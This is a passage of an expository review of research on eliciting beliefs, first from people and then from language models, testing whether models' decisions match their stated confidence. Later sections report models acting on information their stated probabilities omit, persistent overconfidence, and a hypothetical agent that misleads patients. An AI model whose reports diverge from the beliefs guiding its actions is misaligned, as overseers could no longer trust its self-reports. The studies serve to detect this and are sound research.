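| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report gives the best overall chance of winning. Reporting 0.7 instead lowers that chance by only one percentage point, while the chance of winning if the urn is blue rises from 36% to 51%. The temptation to report a less extreme probability is greater for someone who is nearly certain. With a true probability of 0.99, reporting 0.89 raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 2% to 21% and barely lowers it if the urn is red.

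Danz and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, aiming for about 60 students in each. The first version gave students full numerical information about their chances of winning. Many reports were wrong, and the errors leaned towards 50%. In a 2020 version of the paper, the error rate with this information was above 40%, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful.

A second version left out the numbers. Errors were much less common and no longer biased in any direction, so the students had understood the question. In a third, students learned about their chances only from feedback after each round. They began with as few errors as the group without numbers and ended with as many as the group with full information. The fourth added a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. Reports were then no longer biased towards the middle, though many were still wrong.

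The calculator's effect suggests that students struggled partly because they had to combine two chances into one. But in a further test, Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs, told students the chance of red, and asked them to choose a row from a table like the one above. Most students did not choose the row with the highest overall chance of winning, and their choices leaned towards the middle. They may have wanted a reasonable chance of winning whether or not red came up, or felt that one percentage point wasn't worth the trouble.

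Economists had blamed risk aversion for reports that were too close to 50%. Hossain and Okui's rule gives a risk-averse maximiser of expected utility no reason to distort a report, yet the same pattern appeared. Risk aversion may well matter under the older quadratic rule, but it cannot be the only cause, so correcting for it alone will not remove all of the bias. A later *Replication Report* on the study confirmed the bias using the original data, so it supports the analysis more than it shows that the effect would occur again.

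Payment can still improve reports. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which reports were best with a proper rule, worse with an improper one, and worst with no payment. However, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that proper rules, despite their theoretical advantages over unpaid reports, did not always produce better data. If participants trust the researcher, the version without numbers is a compromise. The honest report still gives them the best chance of winning, and they don't see the figures that tempt people away from it.

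The last experiment by Danz and colleagues was about people's beliefs about themselves. It repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. Participants chose whether to compete in a tournament and reported their beliefs about their rank. One version gave them numerical information about the payment for reported beliefs, and the other did not. Men competed more than women in both versions. Without the numbers, men were more overconfident about their rank than women, which helped to explain why more of them competed, as in the original study. With the numbers, reported beliefs moved towards the middle, the gender gap in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped to explain who competed.

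## Do language models decide rationally given their own estimates of success?

Language models are in some ways easier to study than people, because researchers can test a model hundreds of times, ask it for a probability before every decision and find out separately which tasks it can do. Barkan and colleagues did this in December 2025 and concluded that every model they tested was overconfident but made approximately rational decisions given its own estimates. If they are right, researchers can attribute a model's bad choices to poor self-knowledge rather than to how it chooses. The evidence for overconfidence is good, but the evidence that the decisions were rational is weaker than it looks.

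### Nine contracts, half of them solvable

The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming problems. Barkan and colleagues found 271 problems that every tested model solved and 193 that every model failed. They then listed all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable problems and filled each place with a random problem of the right kind. All the models faced the same 512 sequences, except that the researchers replaced some problems for two models released later.

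The prompt described the model as a contractor that earned $1 for code that passed all the tests and paid $1 for code that failed any. For each contract, the model stated its likelihood of success and its decision in one line. It wrote the code and learned whether it worked only if it accepted the contract. Earlier contracts stayed in the text the model could read, so it could learn from them. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because the model might otherwise have solved the problem before estimating its chances.

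Suppose a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

(a − b) / 2.

Accepting every contract, declining every contract, or flipping a coin earns 0. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn 50 cents per contract.

A model can profit in this experiment without self-knowledge in the strict sense of knowing how it differs from other models. Every model solves the solvable problems and fails the others, so a model can do well by recognising which problems are hard for language models in general.

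All the models stayed overconfident through all nine contracts, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little but its acceptance rate a lot. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of what it was offered, and its profit had risen, though its discrimination had not improved. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in discrimination.

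If a model that accepts every contract has an expected profit of 0, declining contracts at random leaves it at 0. Accepting fewer contracts raises profit only if the model already gives higher confidence to solvable contracts than to unsolvable ones. For example, suppose a model's area under the ROC curve is 0.7 and its confidence follows a bell curve for each kind of contract. If it accepts 90% of all contracts, it takes 96% of the solvable ones and 84% of the unsolvable ones, and earns about 6 cents per contract. If it accepts half, it takes 64% and 36%, and earns about 14 cents, more than twice as much, even though it is no better at telling the two kinds apart.

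Over the nine contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly became more selective, and so made better use of information it had at the start. A researcher who measured self-knowledge by profit would wrongly conclude that it had learned a good deal about itself.

### Estimates before and during a task

The even mix of contracts was artificial, so it may have been reasonable for a model to expect at first to solve more than half of them. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, which compared models' estimates with their results across all of BigCodeBench. All the models still predicted more successes than they achieved, though most were better than chance at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models tended to be better calibrated and to discriminate better, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

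The remaining experiment used 499 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a fault in existing software. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls per problem, and estimated their chances of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned about the problem. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

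### From decisions to a utility function

To check whether the contract decisions were rational, Barkan and colleagues first grouped them by the model's wealth, meaning its total profit when it received the offer. Wealth ranged from −$8 to $8. A rational agent may be more willing to gamble when it is $5 ahead than when it is $5 behind, so the researchers allowed each wealth level its own decision threshold.

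The threshold for each group was the one that best separated the accepted contracts from the declined ones. If a model accepted contracts at stated chances of 85%, 90% and 95% and declined others at 60% and 70%, any threshold between 70% and 85% would fit perfectly. The share of decisions that fitted the threshold, averaged over the wealth levels, was close to 1 for every model.

They then used the thresholds to work out a utility function. A rational agent whose chance of success is exactly at its threshold p gets the same expected utility from accepting as from declining. If u(w) is the utility of wealth w,

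p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and applying the equation repeatedly gives the utility of every other wealth level. Every model's utility rose with wealth, as it should for a rational agent that wants money.

Barkan and colleagues calculated each model's risk aversion from the curvature of its utility function, using the standard formula −u″/u′. Every model was risk averse at every wealth level. For most models, risk aversion was roughly constant at wealth levels of −$2 and above, and lower at levels below −$2. They compare this pattern to prospect theory, in which people facing losses often seek risks.

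### Could the models have failed the check?

No model could have failed the part about utility rising with wealth. Rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1)).

Each step in utility is (1 − p)/p times the one before, where p is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, each extra dollar is worth 3/7 as much as the previous dollar. The multiplier is positive for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so utility always rises. It would rise even for an agent that flipped a coin for every contract, or one that accepted only the contracts it expected to fail.

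Checking whether a model's decisions follow a threshold is a real test, because a model could fail it. But the result is hard to judge without knowing how often each model accepted. If a model accepts 90% of contracts, always guessing "accept" correctly predicts 90% of its decisions, so a threshold that predicts 95% removes only half of the errors. If a model accepts half of its contracts, the same 95% removes 90% of the errors. A fitted threshold also can't do worse than always guessing the more common decision, because the researcher can place it below or above all the model's estimates.

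Small groups make the fit look even better. A model can have a wealth of −$8 only at the ninth contract, after accepting and failing the first eight. Only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight unsolvable problems, so this group contains at most two decisions per model. Suppose an agent that decides by coin flip makes two decisions in a group, with different stated chances of success. Some threshold will fit both decisions unless the agent accepts the contract with the lower chance and declines the other, so the best threshold will fit 87.5% of its decisions on average. With four decisions in a group, the figure is about 80%.

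Barkan and colleagues describe their figure both as an average across wealth levels and as the fraction of all decisions that the thresholds predict. These are the same only if the average weights each wealth level by its number of decisions. In a simple average, a wealth level with two decisions would count as much as one with several hundred.

These problems probably don't explain the whole result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about half of its later contracts, so always guessing its more common decision should have predicted its choices poorly, unless its acceptance rate varied sharply with its wealth. Its decisions must have followed its stated chances of success fairly closely.

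That agreement may arise because the model gives its estimate and its decision in the same reply. What a language model writes depends on the text before it, so a model that has just written "90%" is likely to write "yes", whatever it would have decided without the number. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from the confidence that guides decisions, but they treat the close agreement as evidence that the models report their confidence reliably. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the estimates and decisions had come from separate replies.

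The comparison between wealth levels also cannot separate the effect of having less money from anything the model learned by failing, because a model that is $3 behind has failed at least three times. If it lowers all its estimates by ten points after several failures but accepts the same contracts as before, its threshold falls by ten points and it will appear less risk-averse on this check.

The utility calculation also treats every contract as the last. A rational agent with more contracts to come has an extra reason to accept an early one, because it will learn whether it can solve such problems.

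### Three reasons for a high threshold

The positive risk aversion adds nothing to the finding that the thresholds were above 0.5. If we approximate the curvature from two neighbouring steps in the utility function, −u″/u′ comes to

4p − 2,

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.5. Actual risk aversion is only one possible reason for a high threshold.

The check also cannot distinguish inflated estimates from caution. Suppose one model reports its beliefs honestly and accepts a contract only when it believes the chance of success is above 70%. A second model accepts above 50%, but always states a chance 20 points higher than it believes. Both accept contracts when the stated chance is above 70%, so the check gives them the same utility function. Yet the first model may be badly overconfident, while the second has accurate beliefs and makes the best possible use of them.

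The models may also have been following instructions. The prompt included instructions to maximise profit, which implies a threshold of 50%, but also to decline any contract on which "you're not confident you can succeed". It also described past failures as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more judicious. A person given these instructions might reasonably turn down a contract with a 60% chance of success.

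If risk aversion were the explanation and the threshold stayed at 0.7 as wealth rose, the model would refuse a fair coin toss that cost it $1 on tails and paid it a million dollars on heads. The first extra dollar would have utility 1, the next 3/7, the next 9/49, and so on, so even an unlimited number of extra dollars would have a total utility of only 1.75, while losing a dollar would reduce utility by 2.33. Nobody tested this bet, but it is hard to believe that an agent trying to maximise profit would turn it down, so instructions and inflated estimates are more plausible explanations.

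Barkan and colleagues infer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is highly risk averse because its acceptance rate fell a lot while its estimates fell only a little. But a small fall in estimates can change many decisions, whatever the threshold, if most of the estimates were just above it. For example, if a risk-neutral model's estimates drop from mostly 55% to mostly 45%, it will go from accepting most contracts to declining most of them.

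Whatever their cause, the high thresholds probably made the models' profits look more like evidence of accurate self-knowledge. In the question game, overconfidence and loss aversion cancelled out, and the agent got a perfect score. Something similar may have happened with a real model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it had accepted every contract to which it gave more than a 50% chance of success, it would have accepted more contracts and probably earned less.

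The check therefore supports only the conclusion that, within a single reply, the models tended to accept contracts they gave high numbers and decline those they gave lower ones. It does not establish that they chose rationally.

### Inferring self-knowledge from games

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model answers a question for its team or passes it to a teammate, without stating any probabilities. The prompt includes 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right. The teammate's accuracy is the decision threshold, so if the teammate is right 50% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 50%.

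Both options offer the same prize, one more right answer for the team, so loss aversion can't bias the choice. Dienes and Seth designed a bet with two playing cards that has the same advantage. However, the model must work out the teammate's accuracy from the examples, and it must not prefer answering or delegating for its own sake.

Ackerman used questions about science and general facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Each model had already answered them in an ordinary test. The main measure was how strongly being right on that test correlated with choosing to answer in the game, after adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many models showed a significant positive correlation, and newer models tended to do better. But the highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was only 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

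Being right is only a rough indicator of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. For models whose output probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured uncertainty by how evenly the probability was spread over the possible answers. The correlation between this uncertainty and the models' decisions reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

A moderate bias towards answering has little effect on these correlations, much as sensitivity in the betting experiments was mostly separate from caution. An extreme bias is a bigger problem, because if a model never delegates, its decisions don't vary and no correlation can be computed. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman suggests that this may explain GPT-5's poor result. A rational model can look equally bad if its teammate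 is weak. For example, if its chances of success on different questions are 30%, 60% and 90%, and its teammate is right 20% of the time, it should answer every question itself.

The team's score can understate a model's self-knowledge but not overstate it. Suppose those three kinds of question are equally common and the teammate is right half the time. If the model delegates the hardest kind, the team averages (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or 67%. If the model can't tell the questions apart, the team can't expect more than 60%, the higher of the model's own accuracy and the teammate's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in the study whose team score beat both, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most models' team scores were substantially below the higher of the two, which could reflect poor self-knowledge, bias or misuse of good information.

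The models did misuse some information. Nearly 30% of the visible features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. When Ackerman asked the models for their confidence, their answers depended even more on such features than their decisions in the game did.

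Ackerman also tried a "Pass Game" with the same payoffs as the question game. The results were broadly similar, but the decisions were more closely related to how hard the model thought the question would be for college-educated people. As in the contract experiment, a model can do fairly well in this game with a general sense of difficulty. Adding a teammate reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

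Another objection is that a model might start producing an answer and delegate only if none came easily, without assessing its confidence. In a variant where the model had to decide before it could answer, the effect was smaller but most of the selected models still showed it.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test without its original answer. The prompt says the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt saying the first answer had been lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, its score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

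The best models scored about half of the maximum. Ackerman checked whether they could have reached those scores by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to their choices. Ackerman could rule out all three strategies on both multiple-choice sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

This game assumes that the model accepts the feedback and cares more about giving a different answer than a correct one. A model that is sure of an answer has some reason to doubt feedback that the answer is wrong. All the models were more likely to change answers they had been uncertain about. Ackerman takes this as a sign that they simulate themselves differently from humans, but it could also mean that they trusted the feedback less when they were confident.

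### Raising the penalty

Every contract offered a gain or loss of $1. With fixed stakes, an agent that always used the same threshold would look as consistent as one that calculated the best threshold from the payoffs. A rational agent has to change its threshold when the penalty for a wrong answer changes.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models. A right answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100, depending on the penalty set. A rational model would therefore answer only when its confidence was above 9% at the lowest penalty and above 99% at the highest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that the models usually got wrong, they almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties.

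The table shows results for five of the models on this exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided the payoff by 1 plus the penalty to keep large penalties from dominating the average. The "consistent" column gives the share of the model's decisions that a rational agent with the same stated confidence would also have made. The last column shows what the model would have earned if the researchers had applied the right threshold to its stated confidence.

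| Model | Average stated confidence | Consistent | Actual payoff | Payoff with threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

GPT-5-nano could have avoided nearly all of its losses by acting on its stated confidence, but it didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have lost a lot even with the right threshold, because its stated confidence was often far too high. All ten models would have done better by always abstaining, even after the researchers applied the threshold.

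Consistency is a poor measure of good decisions here. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent of the ten models because its stated confidence was so often high enough to justify answering. A model that stated full confidence in every answer and never abstained would be perfectly consistent, even if it was often wrong.

Prompt wording may partly explain why these results differ from the contract experiment's. The contract prompt urged models to decline when in doubt, while Wang and colleagues asked for the model's "best answer" and mentioned abstention only in the scoring rule. However, they also told models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough, and this made almost no difference. They acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not be the belief that guides its decisions. The newest model they tested was Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025,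 so the results may not apply to later models.

Other studies have found that models respond somewhat to the stakes, but less than they should. Moon writes that Kalai and colleagues (2026) found four frontier models abstaining more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Moon also reports that the models in *I-CALM* (2026) reacted much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. A rational agent would respond to both, because its threshold depends on both.

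*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) offered 4 points for a right answer and took away 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. The right option was missing from every question, without the models' knowledge. Moon notes that an instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty. But a rational model should abstain only if its confidence is below 11%, 20% or 33%, respectively, so one that believed one of a few options was right would often guess.

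### Confidence that affects decisions without determining them

Models may still use their confidence despite the flat abstention rates. Kumaran and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer factual questions with four options, and estimated its confidence from its output probabilities. When they later let it abstain, its earlier confidence predicted its decisions much better than the difficulty of the question did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The prompt stated no payoffs, so there was no correct threshold to compare this with.

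The change from abstaining to answering was gradual. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time at a confidence of 97%. Its decisions therefore failed to use much of the information in its confidence. When it had to answer every question, it got 64% right. When it could abstain, it did so on more than half the questions, yet got only 69% of the rest right. Its confidence had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, answering the same number of questions but choosing those on which it was most confident would have given an accuracy of about 94%. A measure based on its abstentions would greatly underestimate the information in its confidence.

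Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects the decision to abstain by altering the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the activity towards high confidence lowered the abstention rate to 7%, and pushing it towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%. This is evidence that confidence affects the decision. However, they had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the change may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself.

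In another experiment, they told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, and abstention rose with that level. But Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. If one of four options must be right, the best one is always at least 25% likely to be, so a rational agent following the instruction would never abstain at that threshold. The prompt described abstaining as asking a perfectly informed model for advice, which may have made it more attractive. Gemma hardly responded to the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one with the highest rate.

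Moon tested whether small open models could apply a threshold to a probability they were given. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the chance that the answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, a dozen models averaged 0.037, and 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and the answer. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46 with its own answers in the prompt, but it hardly applied the rule to its own uncertainty. When the prompt gave no probability and the model could reply only with an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed its abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

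The same dozen models also made choices that no fixed belief could justify. They abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one model. Random variation in the choices could cause some of these reversals, and so could a prompt that changed a model's belief about its answer.

Training did not reliably solve the problem. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when it was asked to keep its reply to a few words.

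## Do the beliefs an agent reports explain what it does?

When a language model states 90% confidence and then declines to answer, it may have chosen badly, it may mind being wrong more than the researcher assumed, or it may have acted on a belief other than the 90% it stated. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests for the last possibility that don't require knowing the agent's utility function. The tests check whether a roughly rational agent that held the stated probabilities could have made the same decisions.

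Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways of measuring a model's confidence: asking it for a number, repeating a question and counting how often it gives the same answer, and reading the probability it assigns to the word "True". They argue that even if models have degrees of belief, these methods may not track them. For instance, a model could state well-calibrated probabilities just by imitating a well-calibrated person, and those numbers might have nothing to do with its decisions.

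### An agent that is roughly rational

A perturbed utility maximiser is only roughly rational. It chooses how often to take each action, and picks the probabilities that maximise expected utility minus a penalty. If q is the probability of answering a question and v is the value of answering minus the value of abstaining, it maximises

q × v − C(q).

The penalty C must be strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards throughout. One such penalty is

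C(q) = T × [q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)],

which is lowest at q = 0.5 and highest when the agent always makes the same choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = T × ln(q/(1 − q)), which is the logit rule for choice noise, solved for v. A noisy agent of this kind behaves exactly like one that pays a price for being too predictable.

Other penalties give other kinds of near-rational behaviour. The logit rule always gives a bad option some probability, but a quadratic penalty can rule it out entirely, as Lin, Yin and Liu (2026) point out in *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*. With C(q) = ¼[q² + (1 − q)²], the solution is q = ½ + v, cut off at 0 and 1. In the question game, where answering is worth −0.4, 0.2 or 0.8, this agent answers 10% of the hardest questions, 70% of the medium ones and all of the easiest.

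A penalty for departing from a default policy models habit. If an agent answered 90% of questions by default and had the same temperature as the noisy agent in the question game (0.5), it would answer 80%, 93% and 98% of the three kinds of question. Yamin and colleagues note that the definition also covers some agents that prepare for the worst case and some with limited attention.

### What an honest report implies

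Suppose an agent reads a patient's record, states the probability that the patient is ill and decides whether to diagnose the illness. Its utility depends only on its decision and on whether the patient is ill. The record can then affect the decision only through the agent's belief, so at any given belief, ill and healthy patients have the same chance of a diagnosis:

P(diagnosis | belief, ill) = P(diagnosis | belief, healthy).

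So once a researcher knows the belief, the decision carries no further information about whether the patient is ill. This is the independence condition. If the decision does carry further information, the agent has used something relevant that its report left out. Yamin and colleagues show that the condition also holds for agents with loss aversion or distorted probabilities, as long as these work through the belief, so loss aversion of this kind can't explain a failure of the condition.

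The definition also implies that choices shift steadily as the belief rises. Let q be the diagnosis rate when diagnosing has relative value v, and let q′ be the rate when it has value v′. Each rate is the best one for its own value, so

q × v − C(q) ≥ q′ × v − C(q′), and

q′ × v′ − C(q′) ≥ q × v′ − C(q).

Adding these cancels the penalties and leaves

(q′ − q) × (v′ − v) ≥ 0.

The diagnosis rate can't fall when the value v rises. Since v is a linear function of the probability of illness, the rate can't reverse direction as that probability rises. This monotonicity condition allows either direction. An agent that wanted to mislead its patients would diagnose illness less often as it became surer of it, and it would still pass, because the test doesn't rely on any assumption about what the agent wants.

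With more than two options, the rate at which an agent chooses one of them may rise and then fall as its belief that the patient is ill increases. Suppose the agent can also defer. When its belief is low, it calls 80% of patients healthy and defers on 20%. When its belief is middling, it calls 30% healthy, defers on 50% and calls 20% ill. When its belief is high, those rates are 5%, 25% and 70%. A researcher scores each option by how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, say 0 for "healthy", 0.4 for deferring and 1 for "ill". The average scores are then 0.08, 0.40 and 0.80, which rise with belief as the test requires. In practice nobody knows the right scores, so the test looks for any set that makes the averages rise.

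### One agent that passes and two that fail

Three imaginary agents each see 300 patients and state a 20% chance of illness for 100 of them, 50% for another 100 and 80% for the rest. All three are perfectly calibrated. The table shows how many patients each agent diagnoses as ill.

| Stated chance | Patients | Open agent | Reticent agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 ill, 80 healthy | 2 ill, 8 healthy | 8 ill, 2 healthy | 2 ill, 8 healthy |
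| 50% | 50 ill, 50 healthy | 25 ill, 25 healthy | 40 ill, 10 healthy | 45 ill, 45 healthy |
| 80% | 80 ill, 20 healthy | 72 ill, 18 healthy | 78 ill, 12 healthy | 40 ill, 10 healthy |

The open agent meets both conditions. Its diagnosis rate rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, and at each level the rate is the same for ill and healthy patients. If a correct diagnosis is worth 1, a false diagnosis −1, and no diagnosis 0, the agent follows the logit rule with a temperature of about 0.27.

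The reticent agent makes the same number of diagnoses at each level, so it meets the monotonicity condition, but it fails the independence condition. Of the 50 patients it diagnoses after stating 50%, 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the 50 it doesn't diagnose. It gives the same probability for both groups, although it can tell them apart quite well.

The erratic agent shows the opposite pattern. Its decisions add no information beyond its reports, but its diagnosis rate rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 50%.

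### Why these two conditions are enough

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient for there to be a perturbed utility maximiser, with some utility function, that holds the stated beliefs and produces exactly the same pattern of beliefs, decisions and outcomes. For this result, the penalty may have straight stretches. If the stated beliefs and decisions meet both conditions, no further test of this kind could show that the reports are false, unless researchers assumed more about the agent's utility or looked inside it.

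The open agent shows how the construction works. With the payoffs above, diagnosing is worth −0.6, 0 and 0.6 at the three levels. At the best rate, the slope of the penalty equals this value, so it must be −0.6 at a rate of 10%, 0 at 50% and 0.6 at 90%. A convex curve can have these slopes because they rise with the rate. For the erratic agent, the slopes at the same rates would have to be −0.6, 0.6 and 0, which is impossible because a convex curve's slope never falls. Different payoffs wouldn't help unless they made the patient's health irrelevant to the choice. The independence condition is necessary because the constructed agent chooses from its belief alone, so it couldn't reproduce decisions that depend on anything else.

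The test is easier to pass than the theorem may suggest. Yamin and colleagues show that the independence condition isn't enough by itself, using the example of an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random. But this agent also meets the monotonicity condition as the theorem states it, because its diagnosis rate is always 50% and so never moves in the wrong direction. Formally, it could be an agent that is penalized so heavily for leaving 50% that no belief changes its diagnosis rate. Passing therefore means little unless the agent's decisions also change with the probabilities it reports.

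The results also rely on the rule that utility can't depend directly on the patient's record. Without this rule, a researcher could assign utility 1 to whatever the agent did with each record and 0 to everything else. Any pattern of decisions would then be rational, even if the agent had no beliefs about illness.

This rule can count a preference as a belief. Suppose an agent states 50% for every patient, although 80% of the old patients are ill and only 20% of the young ones. It diagnoses all the old patients and none of the young, only because it dislikes worrying young people. With 50 patients in each group, its decisions exactly match those in the reticent agent's middle row, so it fails the independence condition. Yamin and colleagues accept that nothing observable distinguishes such a preference from a belief about illness, and they choose to count it as a belief.

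### Sixteen pairs of model and task

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. The heart disease data came from hospital records, and the diabetes data came from a US telephone survey. For fever and for crying in infants, the cases came from probabilistic models built by a pediatrics expert. Each task had 200 cases, and each model went through every case five times.

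The models stated a probability in one conversation and made a decision in another, so the number couldn't influence the decision, though it may have in the contract experiment. The decision prompt asked whether the model could make a diagnosis, and which diagnosis it would choose if it had to make one. Yamin and colleagues combined the two answers into one of three decisions: ill, healthy or defer. The prompt didn't mention any payoffs.

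They measured failures of the independence condition in two ways. First, they calculated conditional mutual information, which is how much a decision reduces uncertainty about the truth once the stated belief is known. It is 0 if the independence condition holds, and all 16 pairs of model and task failed. Second, they trained a random forest, a standard prediction program, to predict the patient's condition from the stated belief alone, and trained it again with the decision added. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% each for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning. For comparison, the reticent agent's decisions would reduce the error by about 30%.

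The two measures often disagree, as these six pairs show:

| Task and model | Mutual information | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.07 | 22% |
| Diabetes, Llama | 0.27 | about 30% |
| Crying, Llama | 0.42 | 11% |
| Fever, Llama | 0.33 | 5% |
| Crying, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.17 | −3% |
| Diabetes, GPT-5 minimal | 0.02 | 0% |

Some disagreement is normal because the measures use different scales. But when the true answer is yes or no, mutual information of 0.42 should let a good predictor reduce its error by roughly 42% or more, unless the extra information is mostly about patients whose condition was already nearly certain. Only five of the 16 pairs fit this rule, the four for heart disease and Llama on diabetes. In the other eleven, either the forest failed to use some of the information or the estimate of mutual information was too high.

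The repeated cases may have inflated that estimate. Suppose two patients both get a stated probability of 40%. One is ill and gets a diagnosis in all five runs, and the other is healthy and never gets one. Decision and truth then agree in all ten rows of data, but the rows come from only two patients, so the agreement could easily be due to chance. Yamin and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested the forest by keeping all five runs of a case together, but they describe no such precaution for the mutual information. Only eight of the 16 pairs clearly failed by the forest's measure. These include all four models on heart disease, so the evidence there is solid.

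Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. An agent can be badly overconfident and still pass, as long as it acts on the beliefs it states. Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the reports against the true outcomes, and the estimated mutual information rose in most cases. For GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease, it rose from 0.08 to 0.33. A rise isn't surprising, because their recalibration method can merge different reports into one, which loses information.

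To test the monotonicity condition, they sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and gave each of the three options a number between 0 and 1, as in the deferral example. They chose the numbers that made the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. This smallest rise was clearly above zero for nine of the 16 pairs and clearly below zero only for Llama on fever, where the violation was small (−0.011). The other six pairs were compatible with no rise.

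No model clearly passed on diabetes. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a smallest rise of zero there, and its decisions didn't help the forest. It may have made nearly the same decision for every patient, in which case neither test had much to detect.

The highest value was 0.266, for Llama on crying. Four rises on a scale from 0 to 1 can't all be above 0.25, so either some neighbouring groups must have had identical choices or Llama used too few different probabilities to fill five groups. A high value on this test therefore doesn't mean that the reports were precise.

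### Noisy reports

An agent can fail the independence condition without deliberately withholding information. Suppose it correctly believes that half its patients have a 40% chance of illness and the other half a 60% chance. It diagnoses only those at 60%, but rounds both numbers to 50% when asked. Of the patients it diagnoses, 60% are ill, compared with 40% of the rest, so its decisions give information about who is ill that its reported beliefs do not.

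Random variation in reports has a similar effect. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the models' stated probabilities typically differed from their average by about 0.10. Telling the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error made little further difference, except for Llama, whose answers changed by about 0.22.

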